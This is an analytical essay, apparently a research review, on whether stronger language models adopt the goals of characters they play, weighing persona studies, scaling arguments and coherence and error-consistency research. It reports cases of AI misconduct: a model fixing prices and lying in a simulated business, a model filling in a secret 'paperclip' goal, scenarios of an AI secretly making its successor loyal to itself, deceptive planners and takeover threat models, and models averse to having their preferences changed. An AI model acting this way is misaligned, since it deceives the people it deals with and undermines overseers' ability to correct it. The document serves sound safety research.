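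They also describe what a post-trained model writes outside a conversation. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated the sentence as a field in a programmer's notebook file and wrote the rest of the file's formatting. A base model would do much the same. This counts against a strong agent behind the Assistant, since one might expect such an agent to show itself outside conversations too. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, also outside a conversation, it changed the subject every time. That is hard to reconcile with the strict form, which Marks and colleagues also consider too strong, and easier to explain with a filter.

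### Separation without safety

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with holders of the operating system view that the character is a mask, but disagree about what is behind it. The online essay *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* doubts that a language model contains any single coherent entity. (A shoggoth is a fictional monster that often stands for an alien mind behind a friendly face.) Yudkowsky and Soares think the mask hides something unknown and not very human. A network good enough to predict everyone must do a lot of its own thinking, and they see no reason for that thinking to resemble ours or serve our interests.

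They argue that separation also holds for good characters. They imagine a company that trains an AI only on the kindest things people have ever written. They say the AI's words might move them to tears, but the kindness would be a performance. The essay in the If Anyone Builds It supplement ends by asking for a further argument that deliberately training an AI to behave like a human makes the inner actress resemble the part. So if the null results do transfer, a developer could worry less that playing a ruthless character will make a model ruthless, but would also have less reason to hope that playing a decent Assistant will make it decent.

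Tests of persona adoption cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides expect null results. The characters could also be dangerous even if the predictor stays separate from them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a future superintelligence that has no goals of its own but simulates Darth Vader.

### Where no text corrects the model

In the council example, Ben's next sentence corrects a predictor that is biased toward Ann's side. But nearly all of post-training consists of conversations between a user and the Assistant, and developers adjust the model to improve the Assistant's replies. If the Assistant's preferences bias the model's predictions of what users will write, this training does little to correct that bias.

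In the coin-flip result of Marks and colleagues, Claude favoured the outcome that led to the harmless task, which looks like a leak of this kind. If the coin were fair, Claude's forecasts of 88% and 1% would have an average log loss of 3.4 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for the base model's roughly even odds, which we would expect from the accuracy argument. Although the post-trained model is the better assistant, it predicts this small piece of text much less accurately than the base model does.

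Character training is even more one-sided. If every training example comes from Darwin, the network predicts them equally well whether it encodes "Darwin believes in the aether" or "the aether exists". This lack of opposing text may help explain why character training moved Llama's representation of truth further than prompting did. It cannot be the whole explanation, since light fine-tuning also used a single character and had much less effect.

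The accuracy argument also supports few conclusions about situations that no document resembles, such as a model managing a factory for months and reading mostly its own earlier output. Its behaviour there depends on how its training generalises, and networks with equal prediction error on ordinary text could generalise differently.

Alexander himself gives a possible counterexample, though he offers it as wild speculation. He suggests that babies start as something like pure predictors, that parents reward and punish them into playing a pleasing character, and that people eventually identify with the character and forget they were ever anything else. If that is even roughly right, the human mind, the one predictor we know from the inside, did not stay separate from its character.

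### Which premises depend on scale

The actress argument should get stronger as prediction improves. A network that is only about as good as the people it predicts can do well by copying their reasoning, but to do much better it needs methods they do not have. Nobody knows how capable a network must be before this change begins, and models may become very capable well before it does.

The penalty in the council example is the same for a network of any size, but its practical effect depends on how good the network already is. The penalty for giving Ben even odds is about 500 times the penalty for giving him 6%, so training should remove large confusions between characters early, even in small networks. It will remove small ones only once there are few larger errors left to fix. A better predictor should therefore show less leakage in ordinary text, though training will reduce the remaining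 leakage only very weakly.

The claim that the predictor has no goals does not depend on its size if it is trained only to predict existing text, but the claim does depend on how much post-training follows. Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that their persona account did not become a worse guide to AI assistants' behaviour during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training substantially. They list as an open question how persona-like models will remain as reinforcement learning grows. The case for separation is strongest for a larger base model that a user prompts to play a part. It is weaker for a model that became more capable through further training as one character, because more of its training took place with no other speaker to correct it.

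## The case that better prediction makes imitated goals steadier and more agentic

A network that predicts better should distinguish more clearly between its characters, but it should also portray each of them better, including those who pursue goals competently. This is the basis for four arguments that the goals in a stronger model's output will be pursued more competently and last longer. Only one of them, about what later training does with planning machinery, directly supports the claim that the model itself will adopt such goals.

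### Predicting a planner takes some planning

Suppose Ann, the councillor who wants to sell the playing field, is one vote short when her turn comes to speak. She will say whatever she thinks will win over a wavering colleague. If the situation is so new that no similar text exists, a predictor can't rely on recall and has to estimate who might waver, which concession would win them over and what Ann would lose by making it, because her words depend on all of this. The better Ann is at politics, the more of this work the prediction requires. A network that predicts competent planners well must therefore do some of their planning, for whatever goal the character has.

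Early signs of this appeared in 2022, when Andreas described a GPT-3 model completing a story in which Syd eats Lou's lunch and then refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou won't notice. He also notes that a network's planning is limited because it does a fixed amount of computation per token, whereas standard planning algorithms can search through branching possibilities for as long as the problem requires. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, so some of the planning may take place in the text rather than inside the network.

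*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the argument for much more capable systems. It rejects "a loose collection of heuristics" as an account of what goes on inside a language model that performs at human level, arguing that predicting agents like humans should take some degree of optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues also expect the predictor to plan on its own behalf. It can't model the whole world in detail to predict what will appear on a web forum tomorrow, so it must choose how to use its computation. They worry that a model could come to treat the rest of the world as one more resource and begin rearranging it to improve its predictions. That goal would be the predictor's own, with no connection to any persona.

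How closely this planning is tied to the characters depends on whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this question in reply to Yudkowsky's 2023 argument that language models are predictors and not imitators. Christiano suggests comparing two forecasts of how a news story will turn out, one where the model predicts the outcome directly and one where it predicts a person reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing human reasoning.

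Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, since a model has tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. But he expected imitating human steps to be the most useful approach for most economically important work. A perfect predictor would gain only a little extra computation from those steps. He expected AI to transform the world well before anyone builds such a predictor, so the question remains empirical.

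If a model plans mainly by predicting characters who plan, its best planning comes with a character who has a goal, and users who want competent work will have it portray competent agents. If it plans in order to predict, its planning is more general, and it may do a good deal of thinking that does not resemble its characters' thinking. In both cases, a stronger predictor contains more functional goal pursuit than a weaker one.

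But the predictor doesn't have to share the goal. A detective who works out a burglar's next move has planned part of a burglary without wanting to steal anything. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to think prediction would remain the predictor's only goal. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text is in modelling the world, which any capable system must do. Once a network has that model, the instruction to output the likeliest next token takes very little extra information to encode, so training gains little by substituting a different goal. "Satisfy human preferences", by contrast, is complicated to specify even for a system that knows everything about the world.

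They are less confident about one detail. A predictor must also encode which data it is predicting and how people collected it. A deceptive agent could avoid storing this by working out which output would bring it the most power in each case, though it would have to store its own goal instead. They still think prediction is the easiest goal to instil among the approaches they know of that might be both safe and competitive.

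### How long a character lasts

A character who plans well will still achieve little if it abandons the plan halfway. Suppose that a model stays in character with probability p at each step, such as a sentence or an action, and that the steps are independent. The chance that it stays in character for all n steps is then pⁿ.

| Chance of staying in character per step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
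|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the character last about ten times as long. A character with a 0.99 chance of staying on course at each step will almost never do so through a 1,000-step scheme. At 0.999, it will more than a third of the time, though an observer checking single steps would hardly notice the difference. If current characters fail to pursue long-term goals mainly because their errors accumulate, a null result on such goals could stop holding quite suddenly as prediction improves.

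This depends heavily on the assumption that steps are independent and a slip is permanent. If a character slips with probability e at each step and recovers with probability r, then in the long run it is in character for a fraction r / (r + e) of the time. With e at 0.01 and r at 0.09, that is 90%, however long the text. Dependence between steps can also make the character less consistent, because a slip becomes part of the context and makes another more likely.

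Characters seem to fade partly because of a steady pull toward the Assistant, as well as through random error. Luz de Araujo and colleagues followed prompted personas for over 100 rounds and found that they moved toward the models' ordinary behaviour. Better prediction might not weaken this pull, since post-training creates it deliberately. The pull helps keep the Assistant in character, so the argument is more convincing for the Assistant than for Lestat or Darwin.

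Some breaks in character may not be errors. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and it replied with many lines of a Python script. Programmers' templates often contain this text, so code is a reasonable prediction of what follows. A better predictor might well do the same.

A stronger predictor may also get better at recognising its own writing. Hubinger and colleagues think that telling machine text from human text is probably easier than writing text that passes as human, because some things, such as the factors of a very large number, are much easier to check than to produce. After writing fifty pages as Darwin, such a model might assign a high probability to the author being a language model playing Darwin. They give an example from GPT-3.5, which wrote an article on the future of AI and then, when asked to complete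 "This article was written by", added "an AI writer". When the same words came before the article, it completed them with "Sophia". This is weak evidence, because it is a single sample from a model that had also been trained to follow instructions. But if the effect is real and grows with capability, human personas could become less stable in long texts and AI personas more stable.

### Machinery that later training can reuse

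A network trained to predict text learns to work out what an agent would do given almost any goal. Post-training then rewards the outputs of one agent with a fairly fixed set of goals. If training tends to adapt existing mechanisms instead of building new ones, post-training will probably connect this general ability to those goals and keep it connected.

Andreas reviews some evidence that a goal can work like an adjustable setting. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit came to track whether a review was positive, and the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit's value. In a later test by Lin, Hilton and Evans, a language model answered about 38% of a set of misleading questions truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to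 be truthful raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained facts about the questions. Andreas suggests that a developer who understood these internal settings could make a model produce goal-directed language just by translating the desired goals into them.

Marks and colleagues call this general ability a kind of "meta-agency" that post-training can put to use for particular goals. Reinforcement learning can also create agency from scratch, as it did in randomly initialized networks that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. But in a language model, it can adapt what the model learned in pretraining. According to the interpretability studies cited in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), persona traits appear as directions in a model's activations early in training and persist throughout.

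Hubinger and colleagues describe how reuse could lead a model to adopt a persona. Text prediction does not directly reward a model for planning ahead, but the people who wrote the text do plan, so a model that predicts them well needs machinery for long-term planning. Suppose developers then reward the model for being helpful. At first it predicts what a very helpful agent would write. But the reward depends only on the agent's output, so training can remove everything else the model knows about the agent and keep only the part that chooses its actions. That planner, previously one part of how the model predicted a character, would then determine the model's output directly, and there would no longer be a separate predictor behind the character.

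They also describe a route that does not depend on this gradual conversion. A prompt supplies a description of the helpful agent, whereas fine-tuning has to store that description in the network's parameters. If the right sort of helpful agent is complicated to describe, and training favours simple solutions, then training might instead produce a planner with some simple goal of its own. The planner could work out which behaviour is rewarded and behave that way for as long as doing so served its goal.

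The best reply is that reuse might not extend beyond the Assistant. Marks and colleagues treat the same tendency to reuse old machinery as a reason to expect a model's agency to stay within its personas. Hubinger and colleagues think it is plausible, but uncertain, that a model fine-tuned on human feedback is still a predictor that has settled on one character. They suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into fine-tuning, or penalising the model for moving too far from its original predictions. Either measure should force the network to keep its ability to predict everyone else.

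The existing null results help little in deciding between these outcomes, because most of them involve only prompts or light fine-tuning. Character training shifts belief more, as we would expect if the reuse argument were right, but this does not show that the model's planning machinery has acquired a fixed goal.

### When the training text describes earlier AI systems

The AI assistant is a character whose source material keeps growing, partly because AI systems produce some of it. Developers train each generation of models on text that includes transcripts of earlier models, as well as news reports, complaints and safety research about them. If a model learns from such text how an AI behaves, and then behaves that way, it will generate more text of the same kind. A model imitating Darwin doesn't add to Darwin's writings, which are finished.

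Marks and colleagues give an example of a goal that probably came from writing about AI. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a phrase about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The model then gave the user a harmless answer. It had filled in a likely secret goal for an AI character, which is much less than having that goal itself.

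Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the link from text to behaviour more directly by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text from which they had filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile nonhuman characters such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These were mock news articles, research papers, science fiction and other texts in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions, choosing badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

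Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in 4,174 short scenarios. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 of the scenarios, there were synthetic documents about similar situations, averaging nearly 2,800 per scenario for each kind of ending. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had none. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at the following rates.

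| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples have a large effect, which extends to situations the documents did not cover. The bad examples have a much weaker effect. The rise from 45% to 51% doesn't show that the AI character came to prefer misaligned actions, because a model choosing at random would score 50%. Scores on the other questions did not rise. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes the predicted character worse, though the filter changed over 9% of the pretraining text and may have had other effects.

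All four models then went through the same post-training, which included fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. However, they found lasting increases in misalignment when they added the bad examples only late in text prediction. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, but this happened only in some versions of the experiment.

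These results cover half of the loop, from text to behaviour. Whether the character reinforces itself also depends on how much its behaviour changes the next generation's training text. As a rough illustration, suppose one generation misbehaves at rate m and the next at rate a + km, where a comes from all other influences and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is below 1, the rate settles at a / (1 − k). With a at 10%, it settles at 12.5% when k is 0.2 and at 50% when k is 0.8. The Tice experiments do not measure k, which also depends on what people choose to write about. An assistant that threatens a user gets far more coverage than one that books a train ticket correctly, so the text may overstate how often assistants misbehave.

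Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why the loop could strengthen as models improve. More of the available training text will come from AI systems, and exceptionally good work will increasingly suggest an AI author. They note that an extremely strong game of chess was most likely played by humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. Asking a future model for research beyond human ability might therefore lead it to predict an AI researcher, possibly a malign one, even if no such system had ever existed. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's related concern that the problem may become far worse once models class themselves as superhuman AIs, which the training text seems to portray much more negatively.

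When a model treats its task as predicting its own output, there may be nothing to correct it, because any continuation it writes is an accurate prediction of what it would write.

On the other hand, the Tice results suggest that developers can break the loop with fairly little training. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. But the resulting character can still change, since Tice and colleagues found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. Their tests were also single multiple-choice questions put to fairly weak models. They describe the questions as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant would behave, so the study shows a change in the character but leaves open whether the predictor has any goals.

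### A character that never leaves the stage

Someone who expects the null results to transfer can accept most of this. A stronger model might play *ANIMASK*'s Isolde Varne for a thousand steps instead of a hundred, and scheme more cleverly throughout. But if a new prompt still replaces her with Darwin and her aims disappear, the model has become better at playing Varne without adopting her goals. The same is true of an AI character that resembles the AI systems in the training text. Of the four arguments, only the one about reuse gives a reason to expect a character's goals to outlast the role, and it applies only after substantial further training.

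This reply is reassuring in practice because roles like Varne's end and developers can block the prompts that set them up. But the model plays the Assistant whenever anyone uses the product, so developers have no unusual context to look for. If the predicted Assistant has a harmful goal, and the model has access to email, a code base or a company's accounts, it can do the same damage as a model that holds the goal itself. Hubinger and colleagues make this exception when they define pure predictors, which would never turn the world into a supercomputer to make better predictions "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that".

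The predictor does not have to be superintelligent for this to matter. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and Hubinger and colleagues think hundreds of such people could pose an existential risk.

Marks and colleagues report a milder case in which a character pursued a goal by harmful means. Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize the profit of a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. The goal came from its instructions, so the episode is not evidence of adoption. If the business had been real, though, its customers would have paid the higher prices whether the network wanted the profit or was only predicting an Assistant that did.

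The distinction still matters for finding and fixing the problem. If a goal belongs only to the Assistant, testers should see it at least some of the time when they give the Assistant realistic work, and developers can change it by changing the character. If the network itself has adopted the goal, it might persist after such a change and might appear in text unrelated to the Assistant. Null results on adoption are some evidence against goals the network has adopted, but almost no evidence about goals that belong only to the Assistant. For harm done in the Assistant's own voice, adoption matters less than how consistent the Assistant's values are and whether they become more consistent as models grow.

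## What a result at one model size says about a larger model

The null results come from a handful of models, so any forecast about stronger ones has to extrapolate. How well these results generalize depends on how adoption would arise. If a model's beliefs and goals moved a little closer to its characters' with every gain in capability, a 70-billion-parameter model should already show some movement. But adoption might require an ability that no tested model has, such as pursuing one aim through thousands of steps. In that case, tests on these models would find nothing even if stronger models would adopt personas.

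### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts out 30% confident that stronger models will adopt personas. If they never will, today's tests have a 95% chance of a null result and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of adoption after a null result:

P(adoption | null) = (0.30 × L) / (0.30 × L + 0.70 × 0.95)

Here L is the chance that today's tests find nothing even though stronger models will adopt personas. Everything depends on this number.

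If onset is gradual, the tested models have already adopted their personas to some degree. If the tests would miss this 20% of the time, L is 0.20 and a null result lowers the probability of adoption from 30% to about 8%.

If adoption appears only above a threshold, the tested models are probably below it. Suppose there is a one in five chance that they have passed it, and that the tests would again miss adoption 20% of the time if they have. L is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.80, and the probability of adoption falls only to about 27%.

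Someone who divides the 30% equally between gradual adoption and adoption at a threshold ends up at 18% after the null result. Adoption at a threshold now accounts for four fifths of that probability, up from half before the test. The null result therefore counts mainly against gradual adoption, and a person who still expects adoption should mostly expect it to come late and with little warning.

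The two kinds of onset probably do not apply equally to beliefs and goals. Probe scores for belief vary continuously, and heavier character training moved them further than light fine-tuning did, so a change in belief would likely show early signs. A goal that matters only if a model keeps to it through a long task could go undetected until the model's error rate is low enough for it to do so. If so, a null result about belief in a 70-billion-parameter model is decent evidence about belief in a somewhat larger one, but an equally clean null result about goals would be weaker evidence.

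The accuracy argument for separation implies the opposite trend from both kinds of onset. If better predictors confuse their characters less, leakage should be worst in small models. A null result in a small model would then be stronger evidence about a large model than it is in the example.

### Two sizes from two families

Testing models of several sizes would help show whether an effect appears gradually or at a threshold. Sturgeon and colleagues tested two models in their persona experiments, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, and describe the effect of character training as clearest on Llama, the larger one. With a persona prompt, Qwen identified as the character 96.3% of the time and scored 58.8 out of 100 for staying in character on open questions. Both results were close to Llama's, so the smaller effect on Qwen doesn't indicate that it was worse at role-play.

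But the two models come from different companies, so differences in training text or post-training could also explain why character training moved Llama's representation of truth further.

Even if size explained the whole difference, two models would be too few to give a reliable trend. Qwen's shift was +0.089, and Llama's was +0.124 at one layer and +0.201 at another. If the shift grows by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, a line through Qwen's figure and Llama's higher one reaches 0.3 at about seven times Llama's size. With Llama's lower figure, the line reaches 0.3 at more than 50,000 times Llama's size.

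The same training can also affect models to different degrees. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, Llama, the larger model, gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions and Qwen 3 8B to 10%. Yet Llama's representation of falsehoods about historical atrocities moved almost twice as far toward "true" as Qwen's. A researcher could therefore find that the effect of training shrinks or grows with model size, depending on whether they measured behaviour or representations.

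Differences between model families can be very large. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) asked 15 models from six families to play 100 characters and answer a standard 30-question questionnaire about morality. Respondents rate, for example, how far they agree with a moral claim on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered each question ten times as each character.

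Costa and colleagues define a model's robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of its repeated answers in the same role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, so its answers typically varied by less than 0.01 points. Grok 4 scored 3.3, a typical variation of about 0.3 points. Model family accounted for 96% of the differences between models (on a logarithmic scale), and size had no systematic effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Claude models, scored 92, so size does not explain the large gap between it and Grok 4.

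### Moral answers in character, by size

Costa and colleagues also measured susceptibility, or how much a model's moral answers depend on which character it plays. For each question, they took the model's average answer in each role and calculated the standard deviation of those averages across the 100 roles. They then averaged these standard deviations over the 30 questions. Most developers do not publish parameter counts, so Costa and colleagues ranked models by size only within a series.

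| Series, from smallest to largest | Susceptibility |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet) | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Lite, full) | 0.81, 1.04 |
| GPT-4o (Mini, full) | 0.66, 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 (Nano, Mini, full) | 0.72, 0.83, 0.82 |
| Grok 4 (Fast, full) | 0.92, 0.77 |
| Llama 4 (Scout, Maverick) | 0.67, 0.71 |

Larger models tend to be slightly more susceptible. Each step up in size raises the susceptibility score by 0.056 on average, about 7% of the typical score, with a standard error of 0.035. A trend at least this strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time (p = 0.150), so it may not be real. The estimate includes a pair of DeepSeek models that differ in version, not size. Without that pair the estimate is 0.051, and without the Gemini pair it is 0.036.

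Costa and colleagues think pre-training mainly determines susceptibility, because susceptibility varied little between models and they found no significant effect of model family. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Family accounted for 54% of the variation, compared with an average of about 36% if the 15 models were sorted into six families at random. With so few models, a real family effect could easily fail to reach significance.

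Even a firmer trend would not be a trend in adoption, because the models gave these answers in character, and the answers are evidence only about what the models say. A better predictor should portray a stern traditionalist and a free spirit more differently, so its susceptibility will rise whether or not it shares the views of either.

### Whether preferences become more coherent with scale

A model could hardly keep a character's goal outside the role if its preferences contradicted each other from one question to the next. Coherent preferences are therefore something like a precondition for adopting a character's goals, and two studies have conflicting findings on whether coherence increases with capability.

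In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 and asked which outcome in each pair they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The largest models produced one in less than 1% of triples.

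They also tested whether a single scale of value could explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted scale predicted choices it had not seen more accurately in more capable models, as measured by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Other results pointed the same way. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they valued most over 60% of the time. More capable models were also more averse to outcomes in which their own preferences would later be reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show any model resisting such changes in practice.

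Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a scale of value to a fixed set of choices. A better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers a decent generator to some other good, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that good. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model passes a comparison if its rate of choosing the outcome never drops as the outcome improves across the seven versions.

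| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence does not rise steadily with model size in these results. GPT-5.4-Mini beats the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model without a reasoning mode, passes 60.0% of the time. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning before answering matters more than size, and the smallest model with reasoning does better than the largest without it. Reasoning helps Nemotron and Claude by only two to four percentage points, and GLM does worse with it.

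Differences in training may also confound the comparison between sizes. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, a process called distillation, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this may make the small model's values more coherent than the larger model's. If so, GPT-5.4-Mini's lead would be due to how OpenAI trained it, and the effect of size alone would remain unknown even within one family.

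The pass rate is also strict, because a single dip anywhere in six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, pass rates of 58.6% and 74.3% would correspond to success on about 91% and 95% of individual steps, a much smaller gap. But a flat line passes, so a model that rejects all seven versions every time gets full marks despite showing no sensitivity to their quality. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest pass rate of the 16 configurations and also the lowest share of comparisons with a statistically reliable trend (58.0%), so flat lines probably account for part of its lead.

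The opposite problem affects GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model in the study. It passed 10.1% of the time, but 87.4% of its comparisons showed a reliable trend. Ajayi and colleagues scored it by the probabilities it assigned to each answer instead of by counting choices. These probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so a dip too small to show up in a count of 20 choices can cause a failure. The 10.1% pass rate is therefore poor evidence that base models lack orderly preferences or that post-training creates them.

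The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Avoiding cycles among fixed outcomes is fairly easy, and a model that fails less than 1% of the time has little room to improve. Models could get much better at this with scale and then level off, while still making mistakes when an outcome changes by degrees. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two versions of the same outcome, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time on average, so they understood the order but did not apply it consistently when comparing those versions with other outcomes. Together, the results suggest that recent models have preferences coherent enough to give a goal some direction, but they offer little support for the claim that coherence keeps rising with size.

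### Where coherent preferences come from

Even perfectly coherent preferences would not be evidence that a model took them from a persona it had played. Both studies questioned models without assigning them a character, so the answers of post-trained models are most naturally read as the Assistant's. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also have more similar preferences, even across developers. They suspect this is because the models learn from much the same text. Preferences that come from training text in general have no particular connection to a persona such as Darwin or HAL 9000.

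One of their own experiments shows that coherent preferences are weak evidence that a model holds those preferences as its own. To map the models' political views, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer policy questions as various American politicians, and worked out a scale of value for each politician in the same way as for the models. The simulated politicians' answers fell into a clear pattern from left to right. The same network thus produced organised preferences for many people who disagree with one another, and it can't have adopted all of them. Any good predictor should give coherent answers when it predicts people whose views are coherent.

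A test of adoption would compare the ordinary Assistant's preferences before and after training on a character. Repeating the test with the same training on several sizes of model from one family would show how adoption changes with size. The existing studies of coherence show at most how size affects a model's ability to hold a goal steadily if it had one.

### Whether errors become more consistent

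A model that had taken on a character's goal would tend to go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models' errors have this kind of consistency. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose error comes entirely from variance scores 1.

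Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen 3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. That could be because harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were still considerably more incoherent.

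In Qwen 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, errors became less consistent with size or stayed about the same, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

That conclusion soon drew criticism on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argued that the experiments do not settle whether the conclusion is right. In replies under RobertM's post, members of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications,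 especially for superintelligence. One of them maintained that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors on a fixed task more consistent, and that the link between incoherence and task length is very robust.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.20 is bias and 0.20 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.02 is bias and 0.08 is variance. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. Variance is also easy to reduce. Averaging four independent attempts by the larger model would cut its variance to 0.02 and bring incoherence back to 50%.

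The result is at best mildly reassuring about persona adoption, since it gives no sign that larger models' mistakes on hard tasks increasingly serve a fixed purpose. But a science question gives a model little opportunity to pursue Machiavelli's aims, and a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks knowledge, not because it has a goal. The measure also doesn't cover what a model does consistently and well, where a competently pursued goal would appear.

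The finding about long reasoning doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefit of reasoning for GPT-5.4's preferences, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly compared attempts that happened to run long with shorter ones. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became somewhat less incoherent.

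### The distance to the frontier

All these models are weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026, and the models with the most informative tests are the furthest behind. Llama 3.3 70B came out in December 2024, when Meta had already released a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Qwen 3 8B was about a year and a half old by October 2026. Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and the newest models in the moral questionnaire study date from that autumn. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger models.

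*ANIMASK* used even newer models, but it recorded only what characters did in stories. This pattern arises because outside researchers can run truth probes only on models whose weights are public. The companies that build the strongest models could run the same probes on their own systems.

Suppose again, as in the invented example, that if adoption occurs at all, it occurs only above some threshold of capability. More capable models are more likely to have passed that threshold, so a null result from them is stronger evidence against adoption in larger models.

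| Chance that the tested models have passed the threshold | Chance of a null result if adoption is coming | Probability of adoption after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 27% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 21% |
| 90% | 27.5% | 11% |

Even in the last row, the probability stays above the 8% we would infer from a null result in today's models if onset were gradual. All of these figures also assume that the tests miss existing adoption only 20% of the time. If the tests were less sensitive, a null result would be weaker evidence against adoption at every model size.

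## Whether the tests could miss a latent disposition

Nobody has measured how often today's tests miss existing adoption, though this rate greatly affects how far a null result should lower the probability of adoption. If onset is gradual and the tests miss adoption half the time, a null result in the invented example lowers the probability from 30% to about 18%, instead of 8%. If they miss it nine times in ten, the probability hardly falls.

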